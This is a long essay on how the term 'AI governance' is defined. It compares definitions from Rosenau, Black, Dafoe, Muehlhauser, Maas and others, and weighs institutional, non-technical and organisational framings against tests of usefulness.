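# How AI governance is defined: which actors, actions and kinds of work it covers

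## What "governance" means and what a definition of AI governance has to settle

AI governance most commonly means the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of improving them. Almost everyone would agree that legislators who write a law on AI and diplomats who negotiate a treaty on military AI take part in it. People disagree about whether the term also covers a company's internal sign-off procedure, a campaign to change what a laboratory's executives do, a fellowship that trains future civil servants, or an engineer's test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

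Two other terms are common in this literature. Advanced AI is AI much more capable than the systems that exist when an author writes, whatever its design. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Alignment is mostly a technical problem, and writers disagree about whether AI governance is simply everything else.

### Government, governance and regulation

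Governance is a wider term than government. The political scientist James Rosenau (1992) distinguished the two in *Governance, Order, and Change in World Politics* to explain how the world keeps some order without a world government. Both words refer to systems of rule that serve a purpose. Government rests on formal authority and, in the end, on police powers, while governance rests on shared goals, which may or may not have a basis in law, and can work where nobody has the power to force compliance. Governance therefore includes governments as well as the informal arrangements outside them. The Commission on Global Governance, quoted in Weiss (2000), defined it even more broadly, as all the ways in which people and organisations, public or private, "manage their common affairs".

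Rosenau did set a lower limit on what counts as governance, which he suggested is "order plus intentionality". World politics contains plenty of order that nobody designed. For example, buyers and sellers haggling for their own ends produce a stable market price without anyone governing. Governance begins once the market has rules and officials who look out for unfair practices. In AI, the going price of a specialised chip is undesigned order, while a state's limit on exporting the chip is governance.

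Rosenau's claim that governance is always effective does not fit AI well. He reasoned that when a system of rule breaks down, people call it anarchy or chaos, not bad governance. On that view, nobody could complain that the governance of AI is failing, which is one of the things people most want to say about it. *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, by the legal scholar Julia Black (2002), defines regulation so that a regulator who fails has still regulated, only ineffectively. It makes sense to define governance the same way, so that whether the rules work is a matter for investigation rather than definition.

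Black defines regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" according to set standards or aims, with some broad outcome in view. The attempt may involve setting standards, gathering information and modifying behaviour. Because regulation has to be an attempt, market forces, culture and technology do not count as regulation, however much they change what people do. The definition does not mention the state, so an industry association that certifies its members' products can be a regulator.

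Most scholars use "regulation" more narrowly. In *What is regulation?*, Koop and Lodge (2015) inferred the word's meaning from the most-cited articles on the subject, twenty from each of six disciplines. In the typical case, a public body intervenes deliberately and directly in the economic activity of private firms, using binding standards, monitoring and sanctions.

Governance is how people make collective decisions and carry them out, through governments and other bodies. Regulation is the part of governance in which someone deliberately steers others' behaviour by set standards, usually with monitoring and enforcement. A statute that fines AI developers who fail to report accidents is regulation on any of these accounts. An industry body that withdraws its certificate from careless members regulates in Black's sense. A shared custom among researchers of holding back dangerous results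 is governance because it determines what they publish, even though perhaps nobody is regulating.

### Arrangements, practice and field

The phrase "AI governance" can refer to existing laws, norms and institutions, to the work of changing them, or to a research field. English has no separate words for these, as it does for the economy and economics. Someone who says that AI governance is weak is talking about the existing laws, norms and institutions. Someone who "works in AI governance" probably tries to change them, for example by drafting rules or advising a minister. A complaint that AI governance has ignored poorer countries may well be about the research field.

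Published definitions differ in which of these senses they use. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) collects many of them. One begins with "the study of norms, policies, and institutions", which makes AI governance a field. Another lists the norms, laws and institutions themselves. A third treats it as the practice of setting up incentives so that people act to bring about a desired outcome. A fourth includes both the field and the practice, as "the study or practice" of governance systems.

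Some disagreements about what belongs to AI governance arise only because the term can mean either a field of study or the arrangements for governing AI. A historian who studies past attempts to put dangerous technologies under international control, in search of lessons for AI, belongs to the field, even though her book is not such an arrangement and may not change any. A company's model-release committee is an arrangement, even if its members have never read a paper from the field. People who disagree about such cases can both be right if they are using different senses of the term, so a definition should make clear which sense it is about.

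### How people decide, and how they should

"AI governance" can also be used descriptively, for whatever processes produce and carry out decisions about AI, good or bad, or normatively, for a good set of such processes. The political scientist Allan Dafoe presented both uses in a 2019 talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, and included effectiveness and legitimacy among the marks of a good set. If three company heads privately decided how fast to build a dangerous system, that would be AI governance in the descriptive sense but a lack of governance in the normative sense.

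The normative use makes the word appealing but imprecise. *The Magic of Good Governance* calls governance a "magic concept", useful in rhetoric as it stands but in need of much more specification before researchers can use it in theory. Black made a similar point about regulation. Once people call an activity regulation, they start to expect of it what they would expect of a government, such as accountability, without anyone having argued that they should. She wanted critics to make that argument openly. With AI companies there is also the opposite danger, that calling internal procedures "governance" gives a firm some of the word's respectability before anyone has examined the procedures.

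It seems safer to define governance descriptively first and then argue about whether it is any good. The field need not be neutral to do this, since people can describe governance accurately while holding strong views about it.

### From AI strategy and AI policy to AI governance

Researchers concerned with advanced AI began using the phrase "AI governance" regularly around 2017 and 2018, alongside two older names for much the same work, "AI strategy" and "AI policy". In June 2017 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published an interview by Wiblin (2017), *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, whose full title also mentions "policy experts". Its topics included who would decide that a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy, and whether the world needed a treaty to prevent a military arms race. Most people would now call both topics governance. Brundage,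 then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also wrote the organisation's careers guide, which used both older names in its title, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*.

The term "governance" came into use largely through the names of institutions. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe founded in 2018, by its own account succeeded two earlier groups, including the Governance of AI Program, which began in Oxford in 2017. A Future of Humanity Institute newsletter from around the end of 2017 advertised an "AI Policy and Governance Internship", combining the new term with the older "policy". The title of Dafoe's 2019 talk still included "strategy", "policy" and "governance".

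The field's name seems to have changed more than its contents. Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) quotes the Oxford programme's mission to examine the "political, economic, military, governance, and ethical dimensions" of the transition to advanced AI. Maas found nearly the same sentence used to define both AI strategy research and the field of AI governance. Taken literally, the second definition is circular, because it lists governance as one of the five dimensions of AI governance.

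Some writers distinguish AI strategy from AI policy. In the definitions Maas collected, AI strategy can mean the big questions, such as whether it would be better for a few actors or many to have powerful AI, while AI policy can mean concrete measures such as standards, codes of conduct and legislation. Many others use the terms loosely or together.

### What definitions are for

Maas's appendix lists eight definitions of "AI governance", along with several of AI strategy and AI policy. For advanced AI, he found 101 definitions across 69 terms. He did not try to choose the best one, but suggested first asking what a definition is needed for. He distinguished three purposes for defining AI.

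People who build AI define it to settle which techniques and research programmes belong to their science and where that science is heading. People who study its effects define it to include both the technology and the people who develop and maintain it. People who regulate it need a definition that officials and firms can use to determine which systems a law covers.

Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where the wording of a law stands in for what lawmakers care about but fails to match it. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s bans weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union then developed a system that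 could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit.

The three purposes also apply to AI governance, with some adjustment. A research community wants to know which work belongs to it, a scholar wants to explain how decisions about AI are made, and a ministry, funder or company wants to divide up money and responsibility. Fewer legal duties depend on the phrase "AI governance" than on "AI" in a statute, so a loose definition is less likely to create a loophole, but it can still result in a grant application going to the wrong department.

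### Whether anyone needs a precise definition

In *Algorithms, data, and platforms*, Nitzberg and Zysman (2022) borrowed a serviceable definition of governance from Wikipedia. "Let us not scuffle about a precise definition", they wrote, since their discussion did not need one. That was reasonable for their purpose. They were writing about digital platform firms that set de facto rules for data and algorithms, and about how countries with very different political economies could make their rules work together. Neither topic depends on exactly where governance ends. But they thought AI needs a clear definition before anyone considers its global governance.

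There is evidence that a field can do without a precise, agreed definition. Koop and Lodge found that the leading articles on regulation hardly ever define it but still share a conception of it. Rosenau and his collaborators met five times over four years to discuss governance and related concepts. They never fully agreed, and preferred to leave their differences in the book rather than weaken it through compromise. Maas points out that nobody thinks environmental policy is meaningless because "the environment" has unclear boundaries.

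But Koop and Lodge found agreement about the typical case. The disputes about AI governance concern borderline cases, such as the engineer's safety test or the company's own conduct, and agreement about the typical case doesn't settle them. Some conclusions also depend on where the boundary lies. "Too few people work on AI governance" could be true if "AI governance" means designing treaties and false if it includes every corporate compliance officer. A funder with a governance budget also has to reject some applicants and should be able to explain why.

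Dingwerth and Pattberg (2006), in *Global Governance as a Perspective on World Politics*, argue more generally that concepts order observations so that researchers can generalise about them, and that "global governance" will help people understand world politics only if they use the term more carefully. Black blamed a very narrow American definition of regulation for a futile debate in the 1980s about deregulation and re-regulation. But she also worried that "breadth can bring incoherence", because if every influence on behaviour is regulation, then the study of regulation is just social science under a new name. She did not think switching to another word would help, because the new word would need explaining as well.

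A rough sense of "AI governance" is usually enough for conversation, but anyone counting the people in the field, paying them or assigning them duties needs a more precise definition.

### Four tests and five definitions

If definitions are tools, it makes sense to judge them by how well they work. Gerring (1999), in *What Makes a Concept Good?*, proposed eight criteria for concepts in social science, among them familiarity, coherence, differentiation and theoretical utility. No concept can do well on all of them at once. For AI governance four questions, close in spirit to his, are enough:

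1. Does the definition capture the clear cases? The European Union's AI Act is one, and a treaty on military AI would be another.
2. Does it exclude the clear non-cases? An engineer who makes a chatbot answer faster is not doing AI governance, and neither is the student who asks it for help with an essay.
3. Does it group work that shares expertise? People who are good at one part should be able to judge, teach or take on the neighbouring parts.
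4. Does it give an institution something it can use? A funder, a university, a regulator or a company should be able to tell from it what to support or who is responsible.

Deciding which cases are clear already takes some idea of what AI governance is, so the reasoning may be circular. The way to avoid this is to use only cases that people classify the same way even when they disagree about the definition, though this leaves fewer cases than one would like.

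A definition that meets one test can also fail another. Applied to AI, the Commission on Global Governance's wording covers both the Act and the treaty, but it covers so much else that it would hardly help a funder decide which applicants to reject. Defining AI governance as "the statutes that parliaments pass about AI" would suit a ministry's legal department very well, but it leaves out the treaty. How much weight each test deserves depends on the definition's purpose. A scholar may care most about getting the cases right, while a funder may care most about shared expertise and practical use.

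Five definitions cover most of what people mean by the phrase:

- The institutional definition: AI governance is the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the effort to make them good.
- The non-technical definition: it is all the work of making AI go well that is not technical.
- The influence definition: it is working out what powerful actors should do about AI and getting them to do it.
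- The organisational definition: it is the system by which an organisation directs and controls its own development and use of AI.
- The public-rules definition: it is the rules, standards and cooperation on AI that states and international bodies make.

The definitions differ little on an ordinary case like the AI Act, except that the organisational definition excludes the Act, treating it as a constraint on the organisation. They differ much more on technical work and on whose actions count.

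## AI governance as the norms and institutions that shape decisions about AI

The institutional definition comes largely from Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists three definitions of the field of AI governance, all of them his. He reworded the definition several times between about 2017 and 2022, and some of the changes affect how much it covers.

### How Dafoe's wording changed

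Dafoe at first used "AI governance" for only part of what he studied. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides from around 2017, he sorted research into three areas: the technical landscape, AI politics and AI governance. The technical landscape meant what AI might be able to do and when. AI politics meant what governments, companies and the public want from AI and how they might come into conflict over it. AI governance meant the search for global norms, laws and institutions that would make advanced AI beneficial.

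By August 2018, Dafoe was using "AI governance" as the name for the whole field. His research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), kept the three areas but renamed the last one "AI ideal governance". He wrote that the field studies "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems", with a focus on five dimensions of that transition. Governance is itself one of the five, probably a leftover from the older scheme, in which it was one part among several.

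He compared the three areas to planning a new city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, which planners need to know. Politics is like dealing with developers, residents and businesses who want different things. Ideal governance is like the master plan, which sets out the infrastructure, laws and norms of the best city they could build together.

The same agenda also describes the "AI governance problem" more narrowly, as the problem of devising global norms, policies and institutions so that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. Dafoe therefore gave two definitions in 2018, this one about designing institutions and a much wider one about getting humanity through a transition.

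In his 2019 slides, Dafoe defined AI governance itself, both descriptively and normatively, rather than the field that studies it. He wrote that good governance is usually effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. He also added a fourth area to the field, policy, meaning the work of turning long-term goals into concrete near-term measures. One example was a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share any extremely large profits with all of humanity.

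In *AI Governance*, an essay on how work in the field can do good, Dafoe (2020) returned to the broad 2018 definition, which centers on the transition to advanced AI, but left out the five dimensions. He instead added that AI governance relates to how people make decisions about AI and to the institutions and arrangements that would help them decide well.

Dafoe's *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022), edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues, gives the fullest version of this definition. Dafoe now defines AI governance descriptively as the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, and normatively as the aspiration that these "promote good decisions (effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate, adaptive)". The chapter then presents the transition to advanced AI as "one formulation" of what the field studies.

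The handbook chapter adds "safe" to the list of good qualities. Its absence from the 2019 list is a little surprising, since the field had worried about safety from the beginning. Probably more important, the chapter treats the good qualities as something people hope for, whereas the normative sense of governance in 2019 required them. Under the chapter's definition, bad arrangements are still AI governance, so one can say without contradiction that a country governs AI badly.

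### The descriptive and the normative half

Suppose a company has a rule against selling any model its safety team hasn't approved. Under the descriptive half of the definition, the rule is part of AI governance if it affects which models the company sells, whether or not it is wise or a government asked for it. Dafoe counts behaviour, norms and institutions from every part of society.

"Behaviour" is rather broad. If every habit that influences AI counts, so does programmers' fondness for a particular programming language, which raises Black's worry that breadth can lead to incoherence. The definition itself lists only policies, norms, laws and institutions. It seems better to follow that list, which excludes mere habits but includes customs that people expect one another to follow.

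The normative half is about whether the company's rule is good, judged by the five qualities. The rule is effective if managers obey it even when a competitor is about to release something. It is safe if it stops dangerous models. It would be more inclusive if the people who bear the risk had some say in it. Its legitimacy depends on whether a private firm has the right to decide such a matter for everyone else, and its adaptiveness depends on how easily the firm can revise it when models change.

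These qualities can conflict. For example, a treaty that most countries have ratified has a strong claim to legitimacy but may take a decade to amend. A committee of three experts can revise its rules in an afternoon, but it isn't very inclusive. Dafoe lists the qualities without ranking them, which is probably appropriate for a definition.

In 2019 he applied the qualities to the processes by which people decide, and in 2022 to the decisions themselves. A good process can still produce a bad decision. For example, a parliament might follow an inclusive and legitimate process, debating an AI law openly and hearing everyone affected, and still pass an unsafe law that makes accidents more likely. Anyone who uses the normative half should therefore say whether they are judging the process or the decision.

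### A funder's version and a synthesis

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, needed a definition of AI governance to explain its grants. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written around the end of 2020, defined it as the local and global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that influence how the development and deployment of AI affect society.

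Muehlhauser's definition resembles the descriptive half of Dafoe's, but it covers whatever shapes the social results of AI, not only what shapes how people build and deploy it. For example, a law that gives generous unemployment pay to workers who lose their jobs to AI would plainly affect the social results. But it might not change any decision about building or deploying AI, in which case it would fall outside Dafoe's 2022 wording. The windfall clause is a similar case, at least if companies go on building the same systems after they sign it.

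Muehlhauser's definition has no normative part. The aim of making governance good appears instead in his description of the work the funder pays for, which he divided into research on what good AI governance would be and "practice and influence" to get companies, governments and others to adopt it. His model was the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991. As the Soviet Union collapsed, two American foundations funded a task force on its nuclear weapons. The task force's report impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill to help the successor states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Under Muehlhauser's definition, the Act counts as governance, while writing the report and briefing the senators count as work on governance.

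In 2022 Sam Clarke adopted the Open Philanthropy wording but changed it slightly, defining AI governance as the work of bringing about such norms, laws and institutions. A law already in force is therefore part of AI governance under Muehlhauser's definition but a product of it under Clarke's.

In 2023, Maas synthesized these definitions, describing the governance of advanced AI as "the study and shaping of local and global governance systems" that affect AI research, development, deployment and use. His definition covers existing and future AI and includes both scholars and practitioners. Like Clarke, Maas treats the field as an activity that works on laws and institutions.

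In Maas's definition, the purpose of AI governance is to help the world "choose the role of advanced AI systems in its future" and then navigate the transition to that world. Dafoe's definition takes the transition as given and concerns how to get through it. Maas's therefore also includes people who want the world to decide against building certain systems at all. It would be odd to exclude them, because whether to build a system is one of the most basic decisions anyone can make about it.

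### The argument for a broad field

All these wordings are broad, and Dafoe meant his to be. The main argument for a broad definition, in his 2020 essay, starts from three perspectives on what AI will be like.

The superintelligence perspective centers on the arrival of an AI agent with vastly greater cognitive abilities than humans. Such an agent might escape human control, so the priority is to make it safe and aligned. This perspective fits best if AI progress is sudden, for instance because a system rapidly improves itself.

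The ecology perspective considers a large and varied population of AI systems rather than a single agent. Some act like agents, and others are more like services or corporations. Collectively, or together with people, they may exceed what humans could otherwise do, though no single system is a superintelligence. Dafoe's examples are Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, in which machine agents displace humans economically without a single moment of takeover, and Eric Drexler's picture of many narrow AI services.

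In the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology, comparable to steam power or electricity. On this view, even fairly mundane AI could reduce workers' share of income, make surveillance cheap, shift military power or undermine nuclear stability. Dafoe thinks most economists and policy analysts see AI roughly this way.

Where one could act to reduce the risk depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from the first superintelligence, it makes sense to concentrate on giving the few groups likely to build it the best possible culture, organisation and safety expertise. In the other two perspectives, the danger may be just as great, but the danger and the opportunities to reduce it are spread over many more scenarios. Some of the harms are structural, like the suburban sprawl that followed the combustion engine, so there is no single developer to persuade. Existing social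 systems then matter more, and the field needs people who understand them.

The more weight one gives to the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives, the broader the field of AI governance should be. Dafoe thought this applied even to someone who cares only about human extinction, because that person also has to consider risk factors, which are conditions that make a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. He compared them to smoking. Policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy, though chemotherapy acts on the disease more directly.

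One of his examples is nuclear war. Better sensors and satellite-image analysis could make it easier to find an enemy's missiles, and so make a first strike more tempting. This could happen without superintelligence, but seeing the danger takes people who know about nuclear deterrence and command systems. In another example, manipulation and polarisation make democracies worse at deliberating, which lowers the chance that they will handle advanced AI competently.

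Since nobody knew which perspective would prove right, Dafoe recommended "a broad and diverse portfolio". He said people worried about the long-term risks of AI should build a "Metropolis", a hub with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island".

Dafoe supported this with the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others to foresee the need for international control. But the fate of the proposals in 1945 and 1946 depended on Soviet–American bargaining, technical details, the design of the United Nations and the personalities of a few officials. No plan from 1913 could have anticipated all that. Dafoe concluded that it would have helped to have experts on many subjects who could adapt what they knew and had the decision-makers' trust. This conclusion is part of his wider model of how research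 informs decisions, which also underlies the influence definition.

The argument is persuasive given its premises, but Dafoe acknowledged that researchers have a harder time choosing what to work on when their field might cover anything. He was clear that he did not want to fund every problem in social science and computer science. He had similarly argued in the 2018 agenda that a wider concept of "transformative AI" lets researchers learn from a larger conversation but may also distract them from the most important impacts, and the same is true of a wider concept of "AI governance".

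Uncertainty doesn't automatically favour spreading effort across the perspectives, either. A person who gives the superintelligence perspective only a one-in-five chance might still put most of their effort there if they think the stakes are much higher or fewer people are working on it. Dafoe's conclusion also requires that good opportunities exist in the other two perspectives and that people from this field are well placed to take them. His examples make this plausible for nuclear stability, but it is less obvious for something like tax law, which already has plenty of specialists.

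The argument is also about how to distribute effort, which is separate from what the term means. Someone could accept every step and fund work on antitrust law, but still call that work antitrust law rather than AI governance. The argument does support a definition that doesn't rule out ordinary policy areas in advance. It gives much less support to including technical research, because a Metropolis can have dense connections to computer science without containing it.

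### Whether the definition covers the whole problem

Defining AI governance only as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition excludes very little. If a misaligned system could ruin the transition, then finding a way to align it is part of navigating well. On that reading, every alignment researcher and everyone who makes AI more secure or reliable works in AI governance. A reader of the 2020 essay raised this objection and suggested that AI governance might just be the non-technical part of the problem.

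Dafoe's own writing sometimes invites this reading. The 2018 agenda has a section on AI safety that lists properties researchers would like AI systems to have, such as staying open to human correction. The essay includes "technical solutions" among the things AI governance research could contribute. According to the handbook chapter's abstract, AI governance includes "the policy and research efforts to make it go well", which covers alignment research if "it" means AI, but not if "it" means the set of norms and institutions.

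In the chapter, Dafoe defends an "expansive" scope, arguing that lessons transfer between parts of the field and that the policy work for different risks overlaps.

Dafoe's best example of a transferable lesson is the control problem, which is how to make an advanced AI system do what humans intend. He compares it to the old political problem of keeping powerful bodies such as corporations, armies and parties under society's control. Existing solutions to the political problem are patchy and sometimes fail badly, as when a military stages a coup. The agenda had already compared the control problem to that of firms chasing profit in ways nobody wanted, and mentioned Enron's accounting and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Dafoe expects the two problems to become entangled as AI makes some of these organisations more powerful.

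For overlapping policy work, he argues that researchers should emphasise "scalable governance", meaning solutions to pressing problems that will also be relevant to extreme ones later. An example might be a legal duty to report serious AI incidents, which would help both people who worry about unfair hiring software and people who worry about losing control of AI. He wrote in the agenda that present and future governance problems overlap extensively and differ mainly in whose interests need representation, whether the governing body must compete militarily or economically, and how much is at stake.

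These are good answers to the complaint that the field is a jumble of unrelated topics. An arms control expert and a competition law expert have different training, but the essay points out that rivalry between great powers already affects competition policy for AI, and both experts need to understand the technology. They share knowledge of AI and of how its policy areas interact, but the rest of their expertise is separate, so the definition only partly passes the test of shared expertise.

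They don't rebut the objection that the definition covers everything. Overlap is a matter of degree, so it doesn't show where the field ends. Alignment researchers also share knowledge with governance researchers, and their findings also affect policy. The comparison with political order weakens Dafoe's position further, because if controlling AI systems and controlling armies are really versions of one problem, there is more reason to include alignment in the field.

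Dafoe's 2018 agenda distinguishes AI governance, which concerns the institutions and contexts in which people build and use AI, from AI safety, which concerns the technical questions of how they build it. The task of governance is to maximise the chance that the people who build and use advanced AI have the incentives, time, training, resources and organisational support to do so for everyone's benefit.

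This also explains why a governance agenda would discuss safety at length. Dafoe wanted to know how much safety costs. On the easy view he described, developers can reliably prevent catastrophe for perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of a system. On the medium view, it takes 10 to 100 per cent. If safety is cheap and barely reduces performance, ordinary institutions will probably manage. If it is expensive and the fastest developer wins the market, the world may need much more drastic arrangements. Governance researchers therefore need to understand what alignment researchers find, but they don't need to do that research themselves, and it doesn't count as governance work.

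The 2022 definition, which covers policies, norms, laws and institutions, puts the boundary in about the same place. A method for training an honest model is none of these, but a company's rule that its engineers must use the method is a policy, and so part of AI governance. Some cases are harder to classify, especially tools that engineers build so that institutions can work, such as a device for checking whether a country is complying with a treaty.

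The institutional definition withstands the objection if "navigate the transition" describes the field's purpose and the list of norms, policies, laws and institutions describes its subject matter. The definition then includes clear cases, such as the AI Act, and excludes an engineer's work on making a chatbot faster. "Navigate the transition" is a good mission statement, but it is too inclusive to be a very useful definition.

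### The wording in 2025 and 2026

The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) uses the formula as a mission statement. When it relaunched as a nonprofit, it described its mission as "helping humanity navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". It credits the 2018 agenda with helping to define the field. GovAI has usually described its research more specifically. In early 2019 it described its focus on its *About us* page as the political challenges that arise from transformative AI, meaning AI with long-term effects as profound as those of the industrial revolution. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI divides its work into streams. One stream concerns risk management at the companies that develop the most advanced models, and includes frameworks for third parties to review compliance.

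Others still use wording similar to Dafoe's. In November 2026 the topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defined AI governance as the study of norms, policies and institutions that can help humanity through the transition. Its examples ranged from global coordination on regulation to incentives for companies to research AI more cautiously. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), Oxford's AI Governance Initiative helps shape how governments and institutions respond to AI, so that advanced systems benefit the public and systemic risk stays under control. This description doesn't mention a transition, but much like the two halves of Dafoe's definition, it includes both existing institutions and a standard for judging them.

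Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy called AI governance a "large tent" and said the organisation would concentrate on the part that might improve the outcome of transformative AI. Even within that part, he often could not tell whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. For example, stricter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might push development towards countries with lower safety standards.

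Open Philanthropy did not strictly separate governance from alignment in its grants. It described its technical alignment grants separately, but *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* includes "particular lines of AI alignment research" among the goals that governance money could support through research and advocacy. A later strategy page, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, groups the work under safety and security instead. Dafoe's career took a similar turn, and 80,000 Hours later introduced him as director of "frontier safety and governance" at Google DeepMind.

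Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work excluded projects that were not likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks, a condition that appears in none of the definitions. A study of how schools should regulate AI in exams would count as AI governance for Dafoe, Muehlhauser and Maas, but it would almost certainly have been ineligible for this funding.

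## AI governance as all non-technical work to make AI go well

The non-technical definition counts all work to make AI go well as AI governance, except the technical work. Drafting a treaty, lobbying a senator and raising money for a think tank all count, but training models to be honest does not.

Few organisations publish this as their official definition of AI governance. It is more of a working assumption, stated most clearly in the comments under Dafoe's 2020 essay.

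### The exchange under Dafoe's essay

A reader using the name Pongo suggested there that AI governance might just be the non-technical part of the problem. According to the EA Forum page *All of Pongo's Comments + Replies*, Markus Anderljung replied. Dafoe thanks Anderljung in the essay for his input, and Anderljung later became GovAI's head of research.

Pongo began by asking why such a broad range of work should be put in one category. As Pongo understood the essay, AI governance deals with misuse, accidents and structural risks (harms that arise from competition, incentives or institutions rather than from one actor's malice or mistake). These problems might arise under any of Dafoe's three perspectives on AI, and people might tackle them through policy, new institutions or education. In Pongo's example, one group has to steer a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, like the secret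 wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Another group wants policies that protect equality while AI spreads through the economy as a general-purpose technology. Pongo found it less confusing to think about the two separately.

Anderljung gave two reasons for keeping the broad category. First, the two problems require overlapping expertise. Someone who works on the superintelligence project might study how governments developed earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and would probably learn things that also help with the other problem. Second, nobody yet knew which problems in AI governance were the most pressing, so it was too early to specialise. He expected people to specialise as the field grew, and he agreed that they should probably already think about the two problems separately.

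Pongo doubted the overlap. The point about specialising seemed fair, but Pongo still didn't know what the category was, since the essay's line about navigating the transition seemed to cover the entire problem of AI risk. Pongo guessed that the term might mean "all the non-technical stuff that we need to sort out regarding AI risk".

Anderljung called this a great first guess and "basically my favourite definition", though he thought negative definitions probably weren't very satisfactory. He offered a more precise version, which he believed came from Dafoe or from Jade Leung, another GovAI researcher. Its descriptive part covers the context and institutions that shape the incentives and behaviour of AI's developers and users, and its normative part covers how we should navigate the transition. He said even this version was "not quite the definition we want".

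Pongo accepted the negative definition but was not convinced that any positive one "hits the same bundle of work". Still, Pongo could see why people would want a name for the non-technical work "even before we know what the correct categories are within that".

Pongo seems to have been right about the positive definition. Anderljung's more precise version is the institutional definition, which covers different work. Its descriptive part leaves out a student society that recruits mathematicians into alignment research, because the society has little effect on the institutions that shape developers' incentives, even though it does non-technical work to make AI go well. Its normative part is too broad, because alignment research, which is technical, also helps humanity navigate the transition.

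### The case for a catch-all

Defining AI governance as all non-technical work to make AI go well has a real advantage in a young field, because useful work isn't left out just because nobody thought to list it. Every useful piece of work is either technical or not, so the two categories together cover everything. A definition that states what the field includes requires guessing which kinds of work matter. If researchers in 2020 had defined their field as the design of treaties, someone who wanted to study how a company's board could restrain its chief executive would have had no obvious place in it.

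The definition is also easy to apply to clear cases. It includes drafting the AI Act but not making a chatbot answer faster. Like Clarke's wording, though, it covers only work, so it leaves out the Act itself.

Non-technical work may have more unity than its name suggests. *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* (2022) came from a doctoral researcher who studied the use of AI in criminal evidence. The researcher had a first degree in AI and was excited to see how to fix the faulty systems that kept turning up. But the people involved already knew how to fix them and didn't bother, because careless systems are faster and cheaper to deploy. The researcher concluded that even a perfect technical solution to alignment would not be enough, since someone would still have to get people to use it. LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, similarly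 describes solving technical alignment as necessary but "by no means sufficient" on its AI governance topic page.

On this view, non-technical work is everything the world needs besides a technical solution for AI to go well. This gives the category a purpose, even though it is defined as what remains after technical work.

### How newcomers meet the definition

People choosing a career also want to know quickly whether the field has a place for them. In *AI safety needs more than engineers*, a page for 80,000 Hours, Avital recalls assuming that the field needed only technical talent and money, and going to graduate school for medieval history instead. A simple division between technical work and everything else could help someone in that position.

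Fellows in the Ilina Program's *Junior Research Fellowship* for 2026 take either a governance track or a technical track. Governance applicants should have a background in social science or the humanities.

GovAI uses the term very broadly in its recruitment, where it seems to include even fundraising. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* is for people who want a "non-research career in AI governance". The next round, *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, welcomes people from fundraising, operations and events, and lists among its past projects an outreach and brand strategy for an AI safety organisation.

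Other introductory material divides non-technical work into more categories. Avital recommends AI governance or electoral politics to people who are good at navigating bureaucracy, communications to good writers, and operations or field-building to good organisers. The *Fellowship (Winter 2026)* run by ERA, a research programme in Cambridge, had three tracks: AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety.

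BlueDot's free introductory course, *Frontier AI Governance*, defines its subject by what it includes: the policy, coordination and institutional decisions that shape how people develop and deploy increasingly capable AI. BlueDot tells applicants that the course isn't about corporate compliance, and it welcomes engineers. Even the EA Forum, where Anderljung named his favourite definition, uses the institutional wording on its topic page.

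People often divide the field into technical and non-technical work, but they less often call all the non-technical work "AI governance".

Calling all non-technical work "governance" helps a medievalist find a place in the field, but it may also keep engineers out. According to *Techies Wanted*, many people with technical backgrounds would suit AI policy but aren't considering it, and most of the roles don't require the political experience or unusual social skills that people imagine. *Technical governance*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, describes people with quantitative backgrounds as "badly undersupplied" in governance and policy work. Neither source attributes this to the label, but an engineer who has to choose between "technical" and "governance" will probably choose "technical" and look no further.

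### What the members of a residual category share

A residual category is whatever remains after you remove a named part from a whole. Invertebrates, for example, are all the animals that aren't vertebrates. Knowing that an animal has no backbone tells you little else about it, including which animals it is most closely related to. Starfish and beetles are both invertebrates, yet starfish are more closely related to humans than to beetles.

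Non-technical work on AI is varied. *Aptitudes for AI governance work* describes eight aptitudes, only the first four of which are for research, and the list leaves out support work such as payroll and event planning. The doctoral researcher who wanted separate funding for non-technical work complained that a technical grantmaker might not understand a project on trade secret law. That is probably true, but a sociologist might not understand it either. The researcher also concedes that lawyers don't know enough social science, and policy researchers don't know enough law, to work alone. A single fund for all non-technical work would still need experts from different fields to judge the applications.

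The members of a residual category may have something in common, but the definition gives no reason to expect it. Anyone who thinks they share expertise has to show that separately.

### The Manhattan Project and inequality

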